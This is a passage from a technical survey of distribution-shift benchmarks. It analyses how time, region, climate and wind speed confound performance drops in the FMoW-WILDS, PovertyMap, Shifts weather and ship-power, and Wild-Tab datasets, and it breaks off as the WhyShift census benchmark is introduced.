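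Time is one cause of the new ranking, and Rubachev and colleagues found that the number of columns is another. The industrial datasets have a median of 261 columns, against 10 to 23 in the earlier benchmarks, which particularly hurts methods that look up similar training rows. The comparison of random and date-based splits is better evidence about time because it changes the split but not the columns.

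Someone choosing a model for next year's loan applications should therefore train the candidates on older data and compare them on the most recent data. That requires dates, and only 15 of the 53 datasets that may have drifted include them.

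## Satellite images: a regional gap that appears only with time

In FMoW-WILDS, the main hybrid dataset in WILDS, the test images come from later years than the training images and cover the same regions in different proportions. The task is to classify how the building or land in a satellite image is used, with 62 categories such as shopping mall, road bridge and recreational facility. Koh and colleagues adapted the dataset from a collection that covers more than 200 countries. They trained on 76,863 images from before 2013 and tested on 22,108 from 2016 or later, and used another 11,327 from the training years to measure in-distribution performance. Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania appear in every part of the data, but the training and test images show different places.

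Every pairing of year and region in the test data is new, so the dataset is a hybrid only if year and region count as separate attributes. Africa's share of the images rises from 2% in training to 12% in the later test data, while Europe's falls from 45% to 26% (Crasto and Rolf, 2025, *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*).

### Africa lost 37 points

Koh and colleagues used DenseNet-121 again, this time pretrained on ImageNet. The accuracies are averages over three ERM runs, and the image counts come from Crasto and Rolf.

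| Region | Training images | Accuracy before 2013 | Accuracy from 2016 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,582 | 69.1% | 32.3% | 36.8 |
| Americas | 20,973 | 61.4% | 55.7% | 5.7 |
| Asia | 17,809 | 58.9% | 55.4% | 3.5 |
| Europe | 34,816 | 58.4% | 55.6% | 2.8 |
| Oceania | 1,641 | 69.9% | 59.1% | 10.8 |
| All images | 76,863 | 59.7% | 53.0% | 6.7 |

Worst-region accuracy, the benchmark's main score, fell from 58.3% before 2013 to 32.3% afterwards. The worst region was usually Europe in the earlier period, but it was Africa in the later one. Africa had previously been the second-best region, so its own accuracy fell by more than 26.0 points.

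*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compares average accuracy on the early images with worst-region accuracy on the later ones, and notes that the later score reflects shifts in both time and region. This comparison gives a gap of 27.4 points, again less than Africa's own loss.

The early African score is the least certain number in the table. If Africa's share of the early test images is the same as in training, the score is based on about 230 images. Some of these may show the same place in different years, since the original collection contained series of images and Koh and colleagues treated each image as a separate example. If all 230 images were independent, the standard error would be about three points, but even an error of ten points would leave most of the drop unexplained.

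The decline had already begun in the years between training and testing. On validation images from 2013 to 2016, average accuracy was only 1.7 points lower than on validation images from the training years, but worst-region accuracy was 10.3 points lower. Someone who checked only the average would have had little warning of the decline in the test years.

### Time and region do not add up

If a later date and an African location had separate effects, we could add them. The next table combines the four regions outside Africa, weighted by number of images. For the early period, we assume the same regional shares as in training.

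| | Before 2013 | From 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| Other four regions | 59.6% | 55.7% | −3.9 |

Before 2013, the model was 59.6% accurate outside Africa and 9.5 points more accurate in Africa. Outside Africa, it was 3.9 points less accurate on later images. If the two effects simply added, its accuracy on later African images would be 59.6 + 9.5 − 3.9 = 65.2%. It was actually 33 points lower, so nearly all of Africa's loss comes from the combination of time and region. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) reports the same pattern for a DenseNet model. Its performance was similar across years and across regions taken separately, but varied substantially between combinations of the two.

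Because of this interaction, the new regional proportions can raise or lower average accuracy, depending on which period's accuracies are used. With the early accuracies, changing from the training shares to the test shares would raise the average from 59.8% to 61.2%, since Europe was the hardest region and its share shrinks. With the later accuracies, the same change lowers the average from 55.2% to 53.0%, because Africa is now the hardest region and its share grows.

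The figures also rule out a pure subpopulation shift over regions. If each region had kept its distribution, the model's accuracy on any mixture of them would have been at least 58.4%, Europe's early accuracy, which was the lowest of any region. It was 53.0%. The distribution of images within Africa changed, which a pure subpopulation shift does not allow.

A later experiment, in *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026), removes time from the comparison by using only images from 2016, with all five regions in both training and testing. Its method predicts a set of categories for each image and aims for 90% of the sets to contain the right one. Africa, the Americas and Oceania came close to the target or exceeded it, while Asia and Europe were harder. These results don't show that the model is equally precise everywhere, because a method can reach 90% in a hard region by predicting larger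 sets. Still, recent African images were not the main difficulty for a model trained on other images from the same year and region.

### What recent training images recover

Koh and colleagues also ran a mixed-to-test comparison. They replaced half the training images with images from 2013 to 2018, kept the training set the same size, and used the same test images.

| Training images | Average, from 2016 | Last year (2017) | Worst region, from 2016 |
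|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 only | 53.0% | 48.1% | 32.3% |
| Half before 2013, half later | 57.4% | 54.3% | 48.6% |

With mixed training, the worst region gained 16.3 points and the average gained 4.4, so the difficulty of the later images does not fully explain the drop. Koh and colleagues conclude that the drop is largely due to the shift, and that regions do not differ greatly without a shift in time. The second conclusion seems too strong, because the worst region was still 8.8 points below the average with mixed training, compared with 20.7 points in the original setting.

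The gain may not come entirely from using more recent images, either. Later parts of the dataset contain a larger share of African images, about 8% across the later validation and test sets. If the later training images had the same share, the mixed training set would contain about 3,900 African images instead of 1,582. The control would then have made the African training data both more recent and two and a half times as large. Separating the two effects would require keeping the number of images from each region fixed and changing only their dates.

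### Possible reasons for the collapse

A shortage of training data cannot explain the collapse by itself. Oceania had about as many training images as Africa, yet the model was most accurate there after 2016. The 1,582 African images were also enough for 69.1% accuracy on African images from the same period. Koh and colleagues suggest that infrastructure in Oceania resembles that of regions with plenty of data, so the model can use what it learned from those regions. A small training set might therefore do the most harm in a region that differs from the others and changes quickly.

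New sensors are a weaker explanation. The WorldView-3 satellite began supplying images in 2014, and a different camera can change how the same building looks. But Koh and colleagues found that performance declined gradually, with no sharp change when the satellite came into use. To explain the regional gap, a new sensor would also have to reduce performance far more in Africa than in Asia, where it fell by only 3.5 points.

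Label frequencies are a more promising explanation. African images include many more single-unit homes and far fewer recreational facilities than images from elsewhere. A permanent difference can't explain why the model did well in Africa before 2013, so for this explanation to work, the mix of categories within Africa must have changed. Koh and colleagues found no comparably large change in label frequencies between the earlier and later parts of the whole dataset. But Africa supplied only 2% of the early images, so a large change there could easily have little effect on the total. Their comparison of Africa with other regions appears to pool all the years, in which case more than half of its African images are from 2013 or later.

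*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) provides some indirect support. In its experiment, changing Africa's share of the test images while keeping the mix of categories fixed affected a land-use classifier's accuracy less than changing the mix of categories did. However, the classifier's overall test accuracy was 59%, so the test images may have come from the earlier period, when Africa was not a difficult region.

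Koh and colleagues suggest that African cities and landscapes may also have changed faster than those elsewhere, but they do not measure this. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives some evidence about the kind of change involved, though only for all regions combined. It compares the network's features for earlier and later images and divides the loss of accuracy into three parts.

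| Source of the loss | ERM | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Hard but familiar kinds of image became more common | 2.8 points | 0.3 points |
| The relation between features and labels changed | 0.0 points | 5.3 points |
| New or rare kinds of image appeared | 4.6 points | 1.5 points |

For ERM, the loss came from changes in what the images showed. A change in label frequencies would normally appear partly in the middle row, because it changes the best guess for an ambiguous image, but gains on some images can cancel losses on others. Only 12% of the test images are from Africa, so the overall result may not describe that region well.

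The other method, DANN, uses unlabelled later images to learn features that look alike in both periods. It largely succeeded, but the same features then corresponded to different labels in the two periods. The total loss hardly changed (7.0 points against 7.4). If the later images contain more homes, for example, matching the features may make some homes look like other buildings.

### Why worst-case training didn't help

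Group DRO reached 30.8% in the worst region, CORAL 31.7% and IRM 30.0%, all slightly below ERM's 32.3%. The first three methods used years as their domains, so Group DRO gave more weight to the training year with the highest loss, although the benchmark is scored by region.

Using regions as domains would not necessarily have made Group DRO give more weight to Africa. In the training period, Africa was one of the two most accurate regions on held-out images, so Group DRO might well have given more weight to Europe or Asia. Crasto and Rolf tried regions as domains with a much larger pretrained network. Accuracy in the worst region was 50.0% with Group DRO and 47.6% with ERM, a modest gain at best given standard errors of about one point each. Average accuracy fell from 67.1% with ERM to 65.0% with Group DRO. Worst-case training can protect a group that is already doing badly in the training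 data, but Africa fell behind only after the training period.

### The same images under different domain labels

Researchers have used this collection to study several settings by changing what counts as a domain or by using only some of the images.

| Work | Domain | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | year and region | hybrid, or domain generalisation if each pair is one domain |
| Yao and colleagues | year | domain generalisation over time |
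| Crasto and Rolf | region | subpopulation shift |
| *Multi-source conformal prediction* | region, in 2016 only | known regions, no shift in time |

The satellite task in Wild-Time uses the same 141,696 images as WILDS but splits them only by year. ERM's accuracy on later images is 54.1%, close to the WILDS average of 53.0%, but the scores by year do not show that accuracy has collapsed in one region. Crasto and Rolf keep the official WILDS split and call it subpopulation shift. Their worst-region score shows the collapse, although the term "subpopulation shift" suggests that each region's distribution stays the same.

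Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, disregard the dates and use 25 countries as domains. They train one model on each country and test it on the others, which turns the images into a test of domain generalisation between places. Their measure of loss compares the transferred model with a model trained on the target country itself:

loss = (accuracy of the transferred model − accuracy of the local model) / accuracy of the local model

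If a transferred model reaches 40% accuracy where a local model reaches 50%, it loses 20% relative to the local model. Koh and colleagues never used this comparison with a local model, which is the ideal control.

Zhang and colleagues then try to predict the loss before anyone trains a model. They represent each country's locations with GeoCLIP, a network trained to match coordinates with Flickr photographs, and calculate how far one country's set of points would have to move to match another's. On the satellite images, the rank correlation between this distance and the loss had a magnitude of about 0.65. Plain distance on the map was the weakest predictor across their datasets, and distant countries may look more alike from above than neighbours do. The GeoCLIP distance could help someone decide which new countries need local training data, but the experiment leaves out the change over time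 that caused the collapse in Africa.

### PovertyMap: new countries and known groups

PovertyMap-WILDS is a hybrid of the same form, with countries in place of years and urban and rural areas in place of regions. It contains satellite images of 19,669 villages in 23 African countries, from 2009 to 2016. A model estimates each village's asset wealth, an index calculated from household surveys. In many African countries at least four years pass between such surveys, so a model that worked in countries it wasn't trained on could fill in missing figures.

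Koh and colleagues trained on 13 or 14 countries and tested on four or five others, and repeated this with five different divisions of the countries. If each domain is a pair such as "Kenya, rural", all the test domains are unseen in training. By Crasto and Rolf's count, 34% of the training images and 37% of the test images are urban. Because these shares barely differ, the part that resembles subpopulation shift comes almost entirely from scoring urban and rural images separately.

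The score is the Pearson correlation between estimated and actual wealth, where 1 means a perfect linear relation. The last column gives the score for the mixed-to-test control, a model trained on the same number of images drawn from all the countries.

| Villages | Familiar countries | New countries | New countries, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Urban | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
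| Rural | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The official worst-group score is the lower of the urban and rural correlations in each division, averaged across divisions. It fell from 0.57 to 0.45, while the overall correlation fell by only 0.04.

The overall correlation is higher than either group's because urban areas are wealthier on average in every country. A model that could only tell towns from villages would achieve a respectable overall correlation, but it could not identify the poorest rural villages. Identifying them matters for deciding where to send aid, and it depends on local signs of wealth. In Kenya and Uganda, for example, a metal roof suggests a wealthier household than a thatched one, but Koh and colleagues point out that the relation may be reversed elsewhere. If so, moving to a new country changes how visible features relate to wealth, which is concept shift, as well as changing the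 landscape in the images.

If a model overestimates every village's wealth by the same amount, its correlation with measured wealth doesn't change, but anyone who applies a fixed poverty line to its estimates will miss poor villages.

Unlike in the land-use data, the same group, rural areas, did worse both before and after the shift. Correlation fell by 0.11 in rural areas and 0.07 in urban areas, so the existing gap widened in the new countries. Mixed training recovered essentially all of the loss in both groups. Special training methods again did not help, with worst-group correlations of 0.44 for CORAL, 0.43 for IRM and 0.39 for Group DRO.

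### Pretrained models have not closed the regional gap

Scores on FMoW-WILDS have risen a great deal since 2021, mainly because researchers now start from CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million images with text. Crasto and Rolf scored 67.1% on average and 47.6% in the worst region with plain fine-tuning of CLIP's large version. These scores are 14.1 and 15.3 points higher than the original DenseNet's, so the gap between them hardly changed, going from 20.7 points to 19.5.

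Crasto and Rolf narrowed the gap by giving the model each image's coordinates. Their best method trains a separate classifier for each region on top of shared image features, then combines the classifiers' outputs with weights that depend on the image's location. For an image of a village in North Africa, for instance, the model can give some weight to the classifiers for Europe or Asia if those regions are relevant. This raised accuracy in the worst region to 55.8%, above the DenseNet's average in 2021, and lowered average accuracy by only half a point.

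About half of the improvement over ERM seems to come from the coordinates. The method reached 51.7% when it used region names instead, just below the best score on the public WILDS leaderboard in November 2025, 51.8%. Satellite operators know where their images come from, so using coordinates is realistic.

*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses years as domains instead. It trains one classifier per year and gives more weight to years whose images resemble the unlabelled test images in style. Average accuracy rose from 46.7% to 50.2%, but weighting every year equally already reached 49.6%, so weighting by similarity added only 0.6 points. Accuracy in the worst region rose by less than a point, well within the variation between runs.

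| Work and method | Pretraining | Average, later images | Worst region | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, ERM | ImageNet | 53.0% | 32.3% | 20.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues, ERM | ImageNet | 46.7% | 30.7% | 16.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues, LADDER | ImageNet | 50.2% | 31.5% | 18.7 |
| Crasto and Rolf, ERM | CLIP | 67.1% | 47.6% | 19.5 |
| Crasto and Rolf, regional classifiers with coordinates | CLIP | 66.6% | 55.8% | 10.8 |

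Other results suggest that overall accuracy and regional equality are separate. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) limits which CLIP features can change during fine-tuning, and raises worst-region accuracy from 40.2% to 42.8% with a smaller version of the network. A simple penalty on any change in the features gave the same 42.8%. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) improves on an earlier method by 3.1 points with the smaller network but only 0.3 with the larger one.

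The generative classifiers of Li and colleagues, trained from scratch, reached 35.8% accuracy in the worst region, compared with 27.5% for ERM. They were also 11.7 points more accurate than ERM on images from the training period. On this dataset, their accuracy on later images was related to their accuracy on training-period images in the same way as for ordinary classifiers. They were therefore better models overall, but no more robust than ordinary classifiers with the same training-period accuracy.

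A more accurate model can vary more in performance from place to place. *GeoBS* (2025) measures how strongly a model's performance depends on location. Foundation models for satellite images, which are pretrained on very large collections, showed less of this bias than models built for a single task. The paper compared two foundation models, CROMA and SatMAE. CROMA was almost always more accurate after fine-tuning, but it was also much more biased.

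Evaluation on old data may help in choosing between models if it measures more than average performance. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* compares four models with nearly the same accuracy on images from before 2013. It then estimates each model's loss on the worst small subset of those images, defined by all available information on place, date and conditions. A CLIP model did best on this test and also on later images from Africa, where its accuracy was 38%, compared with 31–33% for the other three. Four models are too few to show that the method is reliable, but comparing them by region alone would have helped little, because Africa looked like one of the easiest regions in the older images.

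On PovertyMap, coordinates closed more of the gap. On new countries, Crasto and Rolf's best model reached a correlation of 0.82 overall and 0.57 in the worse group, the same as ERM had achieved in 2021 on countries included in its training data. The model represented locations with GeoCLIP, which was pretrained on photographs from around the world. The wealth data used for training excluded the test countries, but GeoCLIP may well have been pretrained on photographs from them.

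## Weather records and ship sensors: two shifts that change together

We could separate the effects of time and region in the satellite images because every region appears in both periods. The standard split of the weather records has no such overlap. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) published 10 million records from the Yandex weather service, spread evenly over the year from September 2018 to September 2019. Each record pairs a reading from one of about 8,000 weather stations with 123 features, most of them outputs of three conventional forecasting models. The two tasks are to predict the air temperature at the station and to predict which of nine classes of cloud and precipitation it reported.

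Every station belongs to one of five climate types: tropical, dry, mild temperate, snow or polar. The training data are 3,129,592 records from the first three types, recorded from September 2018 to 8 April 2019. The shifted test set has 576,626 records from snow and polar climates, recorded from 14 May to 8 July 2019. An unshifted test set has 561,105 records from the same climates and period as the training data.

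### Two empty cells

Malinin and colleagues trained CatBoost, a decision-tree method similar to XGBoost. The table gives the RMSE of its temperature predictions in degrees Celsius.

| Climate | September 2018 to 8 April 2019 | 14 May to 8 July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical, dry, mild temperate | 1.60 | no score |
| Snow, polar | no score | 2.60 |

The error rises by one degree from the top left cell to the bottom right. Both the climate and the time of year change between these cells, so we can't determine from the two scores how much each contributed to the rise. The precipitation task, where accuracy fell from 66.7% to 44.5%, has the same problem.

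A second shifted set, meant for validation, contains only snow climates and runs from 8 July to 1 September 2019. The model's RMSE on it was 2.30, lower than on the test set, whose dates are earlier. This suggests that elapsed time alone doesn't drive the error. Malinin and colleagues point out that the test set's months, May to July, are further from the training data in time of year. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of season, because the test set also includes polar stations, which supply 9% of its records. If the RMSE for snow climates were 2.30 in both sets, an RMSE of about 4.7 at the polar stations would explain the whole difference.

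Malinin and colleagues made the split to test whether a model's estimate of its own uncertainty rises where its errors do. The split suits that purpose because the cause of the errors hardly matters for such a test. They also released the full records, with tools for dividing them in other ways.

### How to separate climate from period

The full records cover all climates throughout the year, so anyone can score the same model on the two missing cells. Here are three hypothetical pairs of results, all consistent with the published 1.60 and 2.60.

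| Known climates, new period | New climates, known period | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 2.4 | Climate accounts for most of the rise |
| 2.4 | 1.7 | The period accounts for most of it |
| 1.7 | 3.0 | The new climates are harder in winter than in early summer |

The third result is quite possible. Snow climates lie almost entirely in the northern hemisphere, so the standard test samples them in late spring and early summer, when most have no snow. Malinin and colleagues note that the shifted sets are warmer on average than the training data, perhaps for this reason. A model trained on milder places might do much worse in a Siberian January than in a Siberian June, and the standard test would not show this.

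Even with the table filled, a drop in performance could come from harder test data rather than from the shift. Temperatures in snow climates, for example, may be harder for any model to predict, so each cell also needs a mixed-to-test comparison.

The records also cover only one year, so May to July 2019 is both a new season and a later date. Malinin and colleagues say the data naturally tend to drift over time, but distinguishing drift from the cycle of seasons would require records from a second winter. If a model trained on the first winter did worse on the second in the same climates, the season couldn't be the reason.

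The 1.60 in the top left cell is probably too low. Rubachev and colleagues, in their review of tabular datasets for TabReD, list the unshifted part of the weather data among those that leak information through time. Its training and test records come from the same months, and stations report about every three hours, so a test record may have a near neighbour in training from the same station on the same day. The tumour patches cut from the same slides have a similar problem. Holding out whole weeks within the training period would give a fairer baseline.

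### The same records split by month alone

Yao and colleagues considered the precipitation task for Wild-Time. They ignored climate and split the records by month, so all five climates could appear in both training and testing, and only the period differed between the two.

The exact months are uncertain. Yao and colleagues write that they trained on data from October to April and tested on data from May to August, but their row counts match training on September to March and testing on April to August.

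| Training data | Average accuracy on later months | Worst month |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier months only | 46.1% | 44.2% |
| Merged from all months | 47.6% | 45.5% |

Training on all months gained only 1.5 points, so Yao and colleagues saw no clear gap and left the dataset out of their benchmark. In *Shifts*, accuracy on the same task fell by 22.2 points when climate and period changed together. This suggests that the missing months account for little of that fall, and that most of it comes from the new climates or the greater difficulty of the test records.

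This evidence is weak, though, because the model was weak. It was a small neural network trained on 640,000 records (5,000 steps of 128), about 13% of those available. Even with mixed training, it reached only 47.6%, whereas CatBoost had reached 66.7% on unshifted data. A network that has learned only a few rough patterns may perform little worse when the season changes. The result is also an average over all climates, so it doesn't show how the model performs on known climates in a new period. A stronger model, scored separately for each climate, would be a much better test.

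### The sensor example and the actual split

Kolesnikov uses the temperature task in Wild-Tab and describes it as focusing on hybrid shift. In his sensor example, hybrid shift means collecting data from sensors in several climate zones over a whole year, so both the zone and the season change.

The weather data meet the condition for source shift, because snow and polar climates are missing from training. They don't meet the condition for temporal shift, here meaning subpopulation shift, because the test period doesn't occur in training. The training records run from September to April and the test records from May to July, so all the test months are new if the domains are months.

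Broader domains would not easily satisfy the condition, because the mixture model requires each domain to have one fixed distribution. If spring were one domain, it would appear in the training data through March and in the test data through late May, but the weather in early March and late May hardly follows the same distribution. The training data does include summer weather from the southern hemisphere, where December is a summer month, but only from the three familiar climates.

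By the formal definitions, the dataset is a case of domain generalisation on both axes. It is a hybrid only in the looser sense that two attributes change. Kolesnikov's appendix is consistent with the stricter reading, since it describes Wild-Tab as the case in which the training and test domains are disjoint.

The appendix says that methods based on decision trees did no better than neural networks because trees can't extrapolate beyond the range of their training data, and domain generalisation requires extrapolation. This explanation fits the weather data, where CatBoost and XGBoost had slightly higher errors than ERM on the shifted test set, but not the benchmark's real ship data. When models were chosen on unshifted validation data, the average errors on the ship data were 1,719 kilowatts for CatBoost, 2,035 for XGBoost and 2,253 for ERM.

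Wild-Tab also describes its data split in two conflicting ways, which affects what the gap means. According to the main text, Wild-Tab first divides the data by time into training, validation and test parts, then divides the last two into familiar and new sources. The unshifted test set would then contain familiar climates in the new period, and comparing it with the shifted set would isolate the effect of climate. According to the appendix, however, Wild-Tab uses the public split from *Shifts*, whose unshifted test data come from the training period. Wild-Tab's weather gap therefore mixes climate and period, as the gap in *Shifts* does.

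### One ship in stronger winds

Wild-Tab's other two datasets come from *Shifts 2.0* (2022), which extended the original collection. Sensors on a merchant ship recorded its speed, its draught (how deep it sits in the water) and other conditions every minute. The model predicts the main engine's shaft power, which determines how much fuel the ship burns. The split again changes two things together. The table shows an ordinary neural network's RMSE in kilowatts.

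| True wind speed | First 39.4 months | Most recent 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Below 19 knots | 1,296 | no score |
| 19 to 40 knots | no score | 1,985 |

Time is a proxy for fouling, the growth of marine life on the hull, and for sensor drift. The training period starts after a cleaning in dry dock, with no further cleaning afterwards, so fouling should generally increase. Wind speed is a proxy for unmeasured parts of the sea state. The shifted validation set covers winds of 19 to 26 knots over 6.6 months. The three periods add up to 64 months, but *Shifts 2.0* describes the data as spanning four years, so some of them may overlap.

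A range of wind speeds can count as a source under the mixture model, but in most other ways it is unlike a hospital or a camera. All the records come from one ship, which can pass from one "source" to another within an hour. The boundary between ranges is also a matter of choice, since 18.9 and 19.1 knots fall in different domains but are practically the same weather.

Wind speeds, like dates, have an order and a scale, so a navigator can see that 30 knots lies outside the training range and by how much. Predicting at that speed is therefore closer to extending a curve beyond the measured points than to working at an unfamiliar site. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) treats such cases this way. In one of its datasets, the model trains on ship speeds of up to 21 knots, and the hardest test uses speeds of 24 to 27 knots.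 The benchmark calls speed a "shift variable" and measures how much less reliable the model's error margins become further from the training range.

The ship data are better described as one source under new operating conditions at a later date, since a true source shift would need a second ship. The best argument for calling wind a source is that it stands in for conditions that were not measured. The ship might need different amounts of power in two records with the same measured inputs because the sea was rougher in one of them.

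### Changed inputs or a changed relation

*Shifts 2.0* includes a synthetic version of the ship data. It keeps real inputs and the same kind of split, but a physics model calculates the power from those inputs, with some random noise added. The inputs contain everything that systematically affects power, so strong wind and a later date can change the inputs but not the relation between inputs and power.

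The neural network's RMSE rose by 3% on the synthetic data, from 1,084 to 1,116 kilowatts, and by 53% on the real data. Most of the real increase probably comes from influences that the physics model or the recorded inputs leave out, such as an unmeasured sea state or faulty readings. This is concept shift more than covariate shift. Even the small synthetic increase may have come from the noise, which was designed to grow with wind speed. The comparison doesn't show whether the real increase comes from the change in wind or in time, because either could bring the unmeasured influences.

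Another synthetic set, of about 2.5 million records, fills in many of the missing combinations by drawing speed, wind, waves, currents and draught independently of one another. Ships rarely travel fast in severe weather, so a model can confuse the effect of wind with that of low speed. The independent draws remove this correlation. On these records, the neural network's RMSE rose to 1,487, while a simpler model based on formulas had an RMSE of 1,213, although it had been the worst model on the real data. The usual test did not reveal the network's weakness because it contains the same correlations as the training data. But the synthetic set varies the weather and the ship's operation without varying the date, so it cannot separate the effects of wind and time.

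### A lower error on shifted data

Kolesnikov compared ERM with nine other methods, including CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, on the weather data and the two versions of the ship data. For each method, he tried 20 random settings and repeated the search three times. He measured the results by mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors.

| Dataset | ERM, unshifted test | ERM, shifted test | Gap |
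|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ship data | 875 kW | 933 kW | 6.6% |
| Real ship data | 996 kW | 1,577 kW | 58.3% |
| Weather | 1.353 °C | 1.741 °C | 28.6% |

No method clearly beat ERM. On the shifted weather data, all ten had errors between 1.73 and 1.77 degrees, a spread about a tenth as large as ERM's gap. The split may be part of the reason, because a method that compares the three training climates could learn what stays the same across them, but that wouldn't prepare it for a season missing from the training data.

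Oddly, ERM's error on the real ship data was lower on shifted validation data (628 kilowatts) than on unshifted validation data (1,002 kilowatts). On the test data, the error was higher under shift, as usual, at 1,576 kilowatts compared with 996 (the 1,577 above differs only by rounding).

The reversal arose mainly because Kolesnikov chose the final model's settings to give the lowest average error on the *shifted* validation data. That error is the score of 628, and minimising it made the model worse elsewhere. When he used unshifted validation data to choose the settings instead, the reversal disappeared.

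| Real ship data, ERM error in kW | Chosen on shifted validation data | Chosen on unshifted validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted validation | 1,002 | 624 |
| Shifted validation | 628 | 901 |
| Unshifted test | 996 | 619 |
| Shifted test | 1,576 | 2,253 |

Selection doesn't explain the whole difference, because CatBoost and XGBoost had lower errors on the shifted validation data than on the unshifted data even when Kolesnikov chose their settings on the unshifted data. CatBoost's error, for example, was 813 on the shifted data and 875 on the unshifted data. The shifted validation records may be a little easier to predict, perhaps because the ship's power varies less in them.

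The shifted test data seem to pose a different kind of problem, since CatBoost's error there was about twice as high. The two sets also differed for a neural network with a more elaborate encoding of its inputs, which did better than plain ERM on the shifted validation data (571 against 628) but much worse on the shifted test data (2,215 against 1,576). Success on one set labelled "shifted" therefore doesn't guarantee success on the other.

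Kolesnikov also had to make new ship splits because the official test data weren't public, so scores on Wild-Tab's version aren't comparable with scores on the *Shifts 2.0* original. He divided the records by a feature called "awind_vcomp_provider", apparently one component of the wind relative to the ship, whereas *Shifts 2.0* used true wind speed. If that component points along the ship's course, it partly reflects the ship's own speed, which strongly affects power. The public records also include no true winds above 26 knots, so Wild-Tab can't reproduce the original test, which had winds of up to 40 knots.

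### The gap depends on how the model is chosen

On the real ship data, choosing on shifted data still reduced ERM's error on the shifted test by 677 kilowatts, but it raised the error on the unshifted test by 377. The gap between them, measured as shifted error minus unshifted error, therefore fell by 1,054 kilowatts.

| Dataset | Gap when chosen on shifted data | Gap when chosen on unshifted data |
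|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ship data | 7% | 28% |
| Real ship data | 58% | 264% |
| Weather | 29% | 40% |

The 58.3% gap thus partly reflects lower accuracy on ordinary data. The model with the 264% gap might be better for a ship that usually sails in moderate winds, since its error there is 619 instead of 996. The other model would suit a winter route through storms better. For both choices, looking at the two errors separately is more useful than looking at the gap.

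The choice between shifted and unshifted validation data can matter more as the training set grows. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained models on between 10,000 and about 10 million rows of eight datasets, keeping the test sets fixed. With shifted validation data, performance on the shifted test set generally stayed level or improved as they added rows. But when the validation data was unshifted, more rows could keep improving the unshifted test score while making the shifted one worse. This decline appeared on several tasks, starting at around a million rows, and affected neural networks more than decision trees.

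The experiments also varied the size of the networks. As the training set grew, ever larger networks did best on unshifted validation data, while on shifted data there was little gain beyond a moderate size. The model selected using unshifted data therefore differed increasingly from the one selected using shifted data.

Wild-Tab's results on smaller amounts of data partly fit this picture. Kolesnikov concludes that more training data reduced the unshifted error but left the shifted error roughly the same. This matches the weather results well. On the real ship data, however, where he chose ERM's settings using shifted records, training on all the data instead of a third reduced the shifted error from 1,978 to 1,576 kilowatts and left the unshifted error almost unchanged.

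Some newer models, called tabular foundation models, have no separate selection step. They are pretrained networks that, like Drift-Resilient TabPFN, take a whole dataset as input, and users usually add the validation records to that input. In the experiments of Rubachev and colleagues, this improved performance on shifted data, but performance still declined at larger training sizes. Using a few representative records to choose a model evidently has a different effect from mixing them into a much larger set of ordinary ones.

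### Later studies with the same splits

Researchers who reuse these datasets usually get both shifts at once. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network*, tested a method that adds learned random noise at each layer of a network. They report lower errors on both the unshifted and the shifted weather data. This shows that the method helps when the climates and months are both new, but not whether it would help a forecaster who faces only one of those changes. Their ship datasets have exactly as many rows as Wild-Tab's, so they probably use Kolesnikov's splits instead of the original ones.

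In TabReD, Rubachev and colleagues consider the shifts in Wild-Tab more extreme than the gradual change that most working systems face, and they count one of its three datasets as synthetic. Their benchmark includes a newer set of weather records, split by date alone. That split can still mix seasonal differences with drift, but it leaves climate out of the comparison.

A ship's sensor can also fail altogether, which removes a whole column from the data. None of these splits covers this case. *TabFSBench* (2025) treats it as a "feature shift" and tests models as more and more columns go missing. The mixture model cannot represent it, because it assumes that all domains have the same inputs.

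The driving data in *Shifts* have a confounded split as well. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses them to test a method for detecting when a model that predicts vehicle movement is given data unlike its training data. The test set adds two new cities, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, along with rain, sleet and snow. If most of the shifted scenes combine a new city with bad weather, a detector that responds only to rain could score about as well as one that responds only to unfamiliar streets. The rain detector would still miss the shift in another new city on a dry day.

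## Census and traffic records: what changes behind a change of place or year

The weather split changed climate and season together, but even when a split changes only one condition, it can be unclear why a model's errors rise. Suppose a model is trained to predict incomes in California and then tested in Puerto Rico. The test domain is unseen, so the setting is domain generalisation. Errors may rise because Puerto Rico has more of the people whose incomes are hard to predict anywhere, or because people with the same recorded age, job and education earn less there. The first is a change in the inputs, P(x), and the second is a change in the relation P(y|x). Reweighting the California data can help with the first but usually not with the second.

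*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces WhyShift, a benchmark built to find out which kind of change does more harm in tabular data. Three of its five datasets come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey (ACS), and the other two concern traffic.

| Dataset | Rows | Input columns | What the model predicts | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
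| ACS Income | 1,599,229 | 9 | income of at least $50,000 | 51 states, counting Puerto Rico |
| ACS Mobility | 620,937 | 21 | a change of address in the past year | the same 51 |
| ACS Public Coverage | 1,127,446 | 18 | public health insurance | the same 51 |
| US Accident | 297,132 | 47 | whether an accident is severe | 14 states |
| Taxi | 1,506,769 | 7 | a ride of more than 30 minutes | four cities |

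A second version of the public insurance data covers New York in four different years.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

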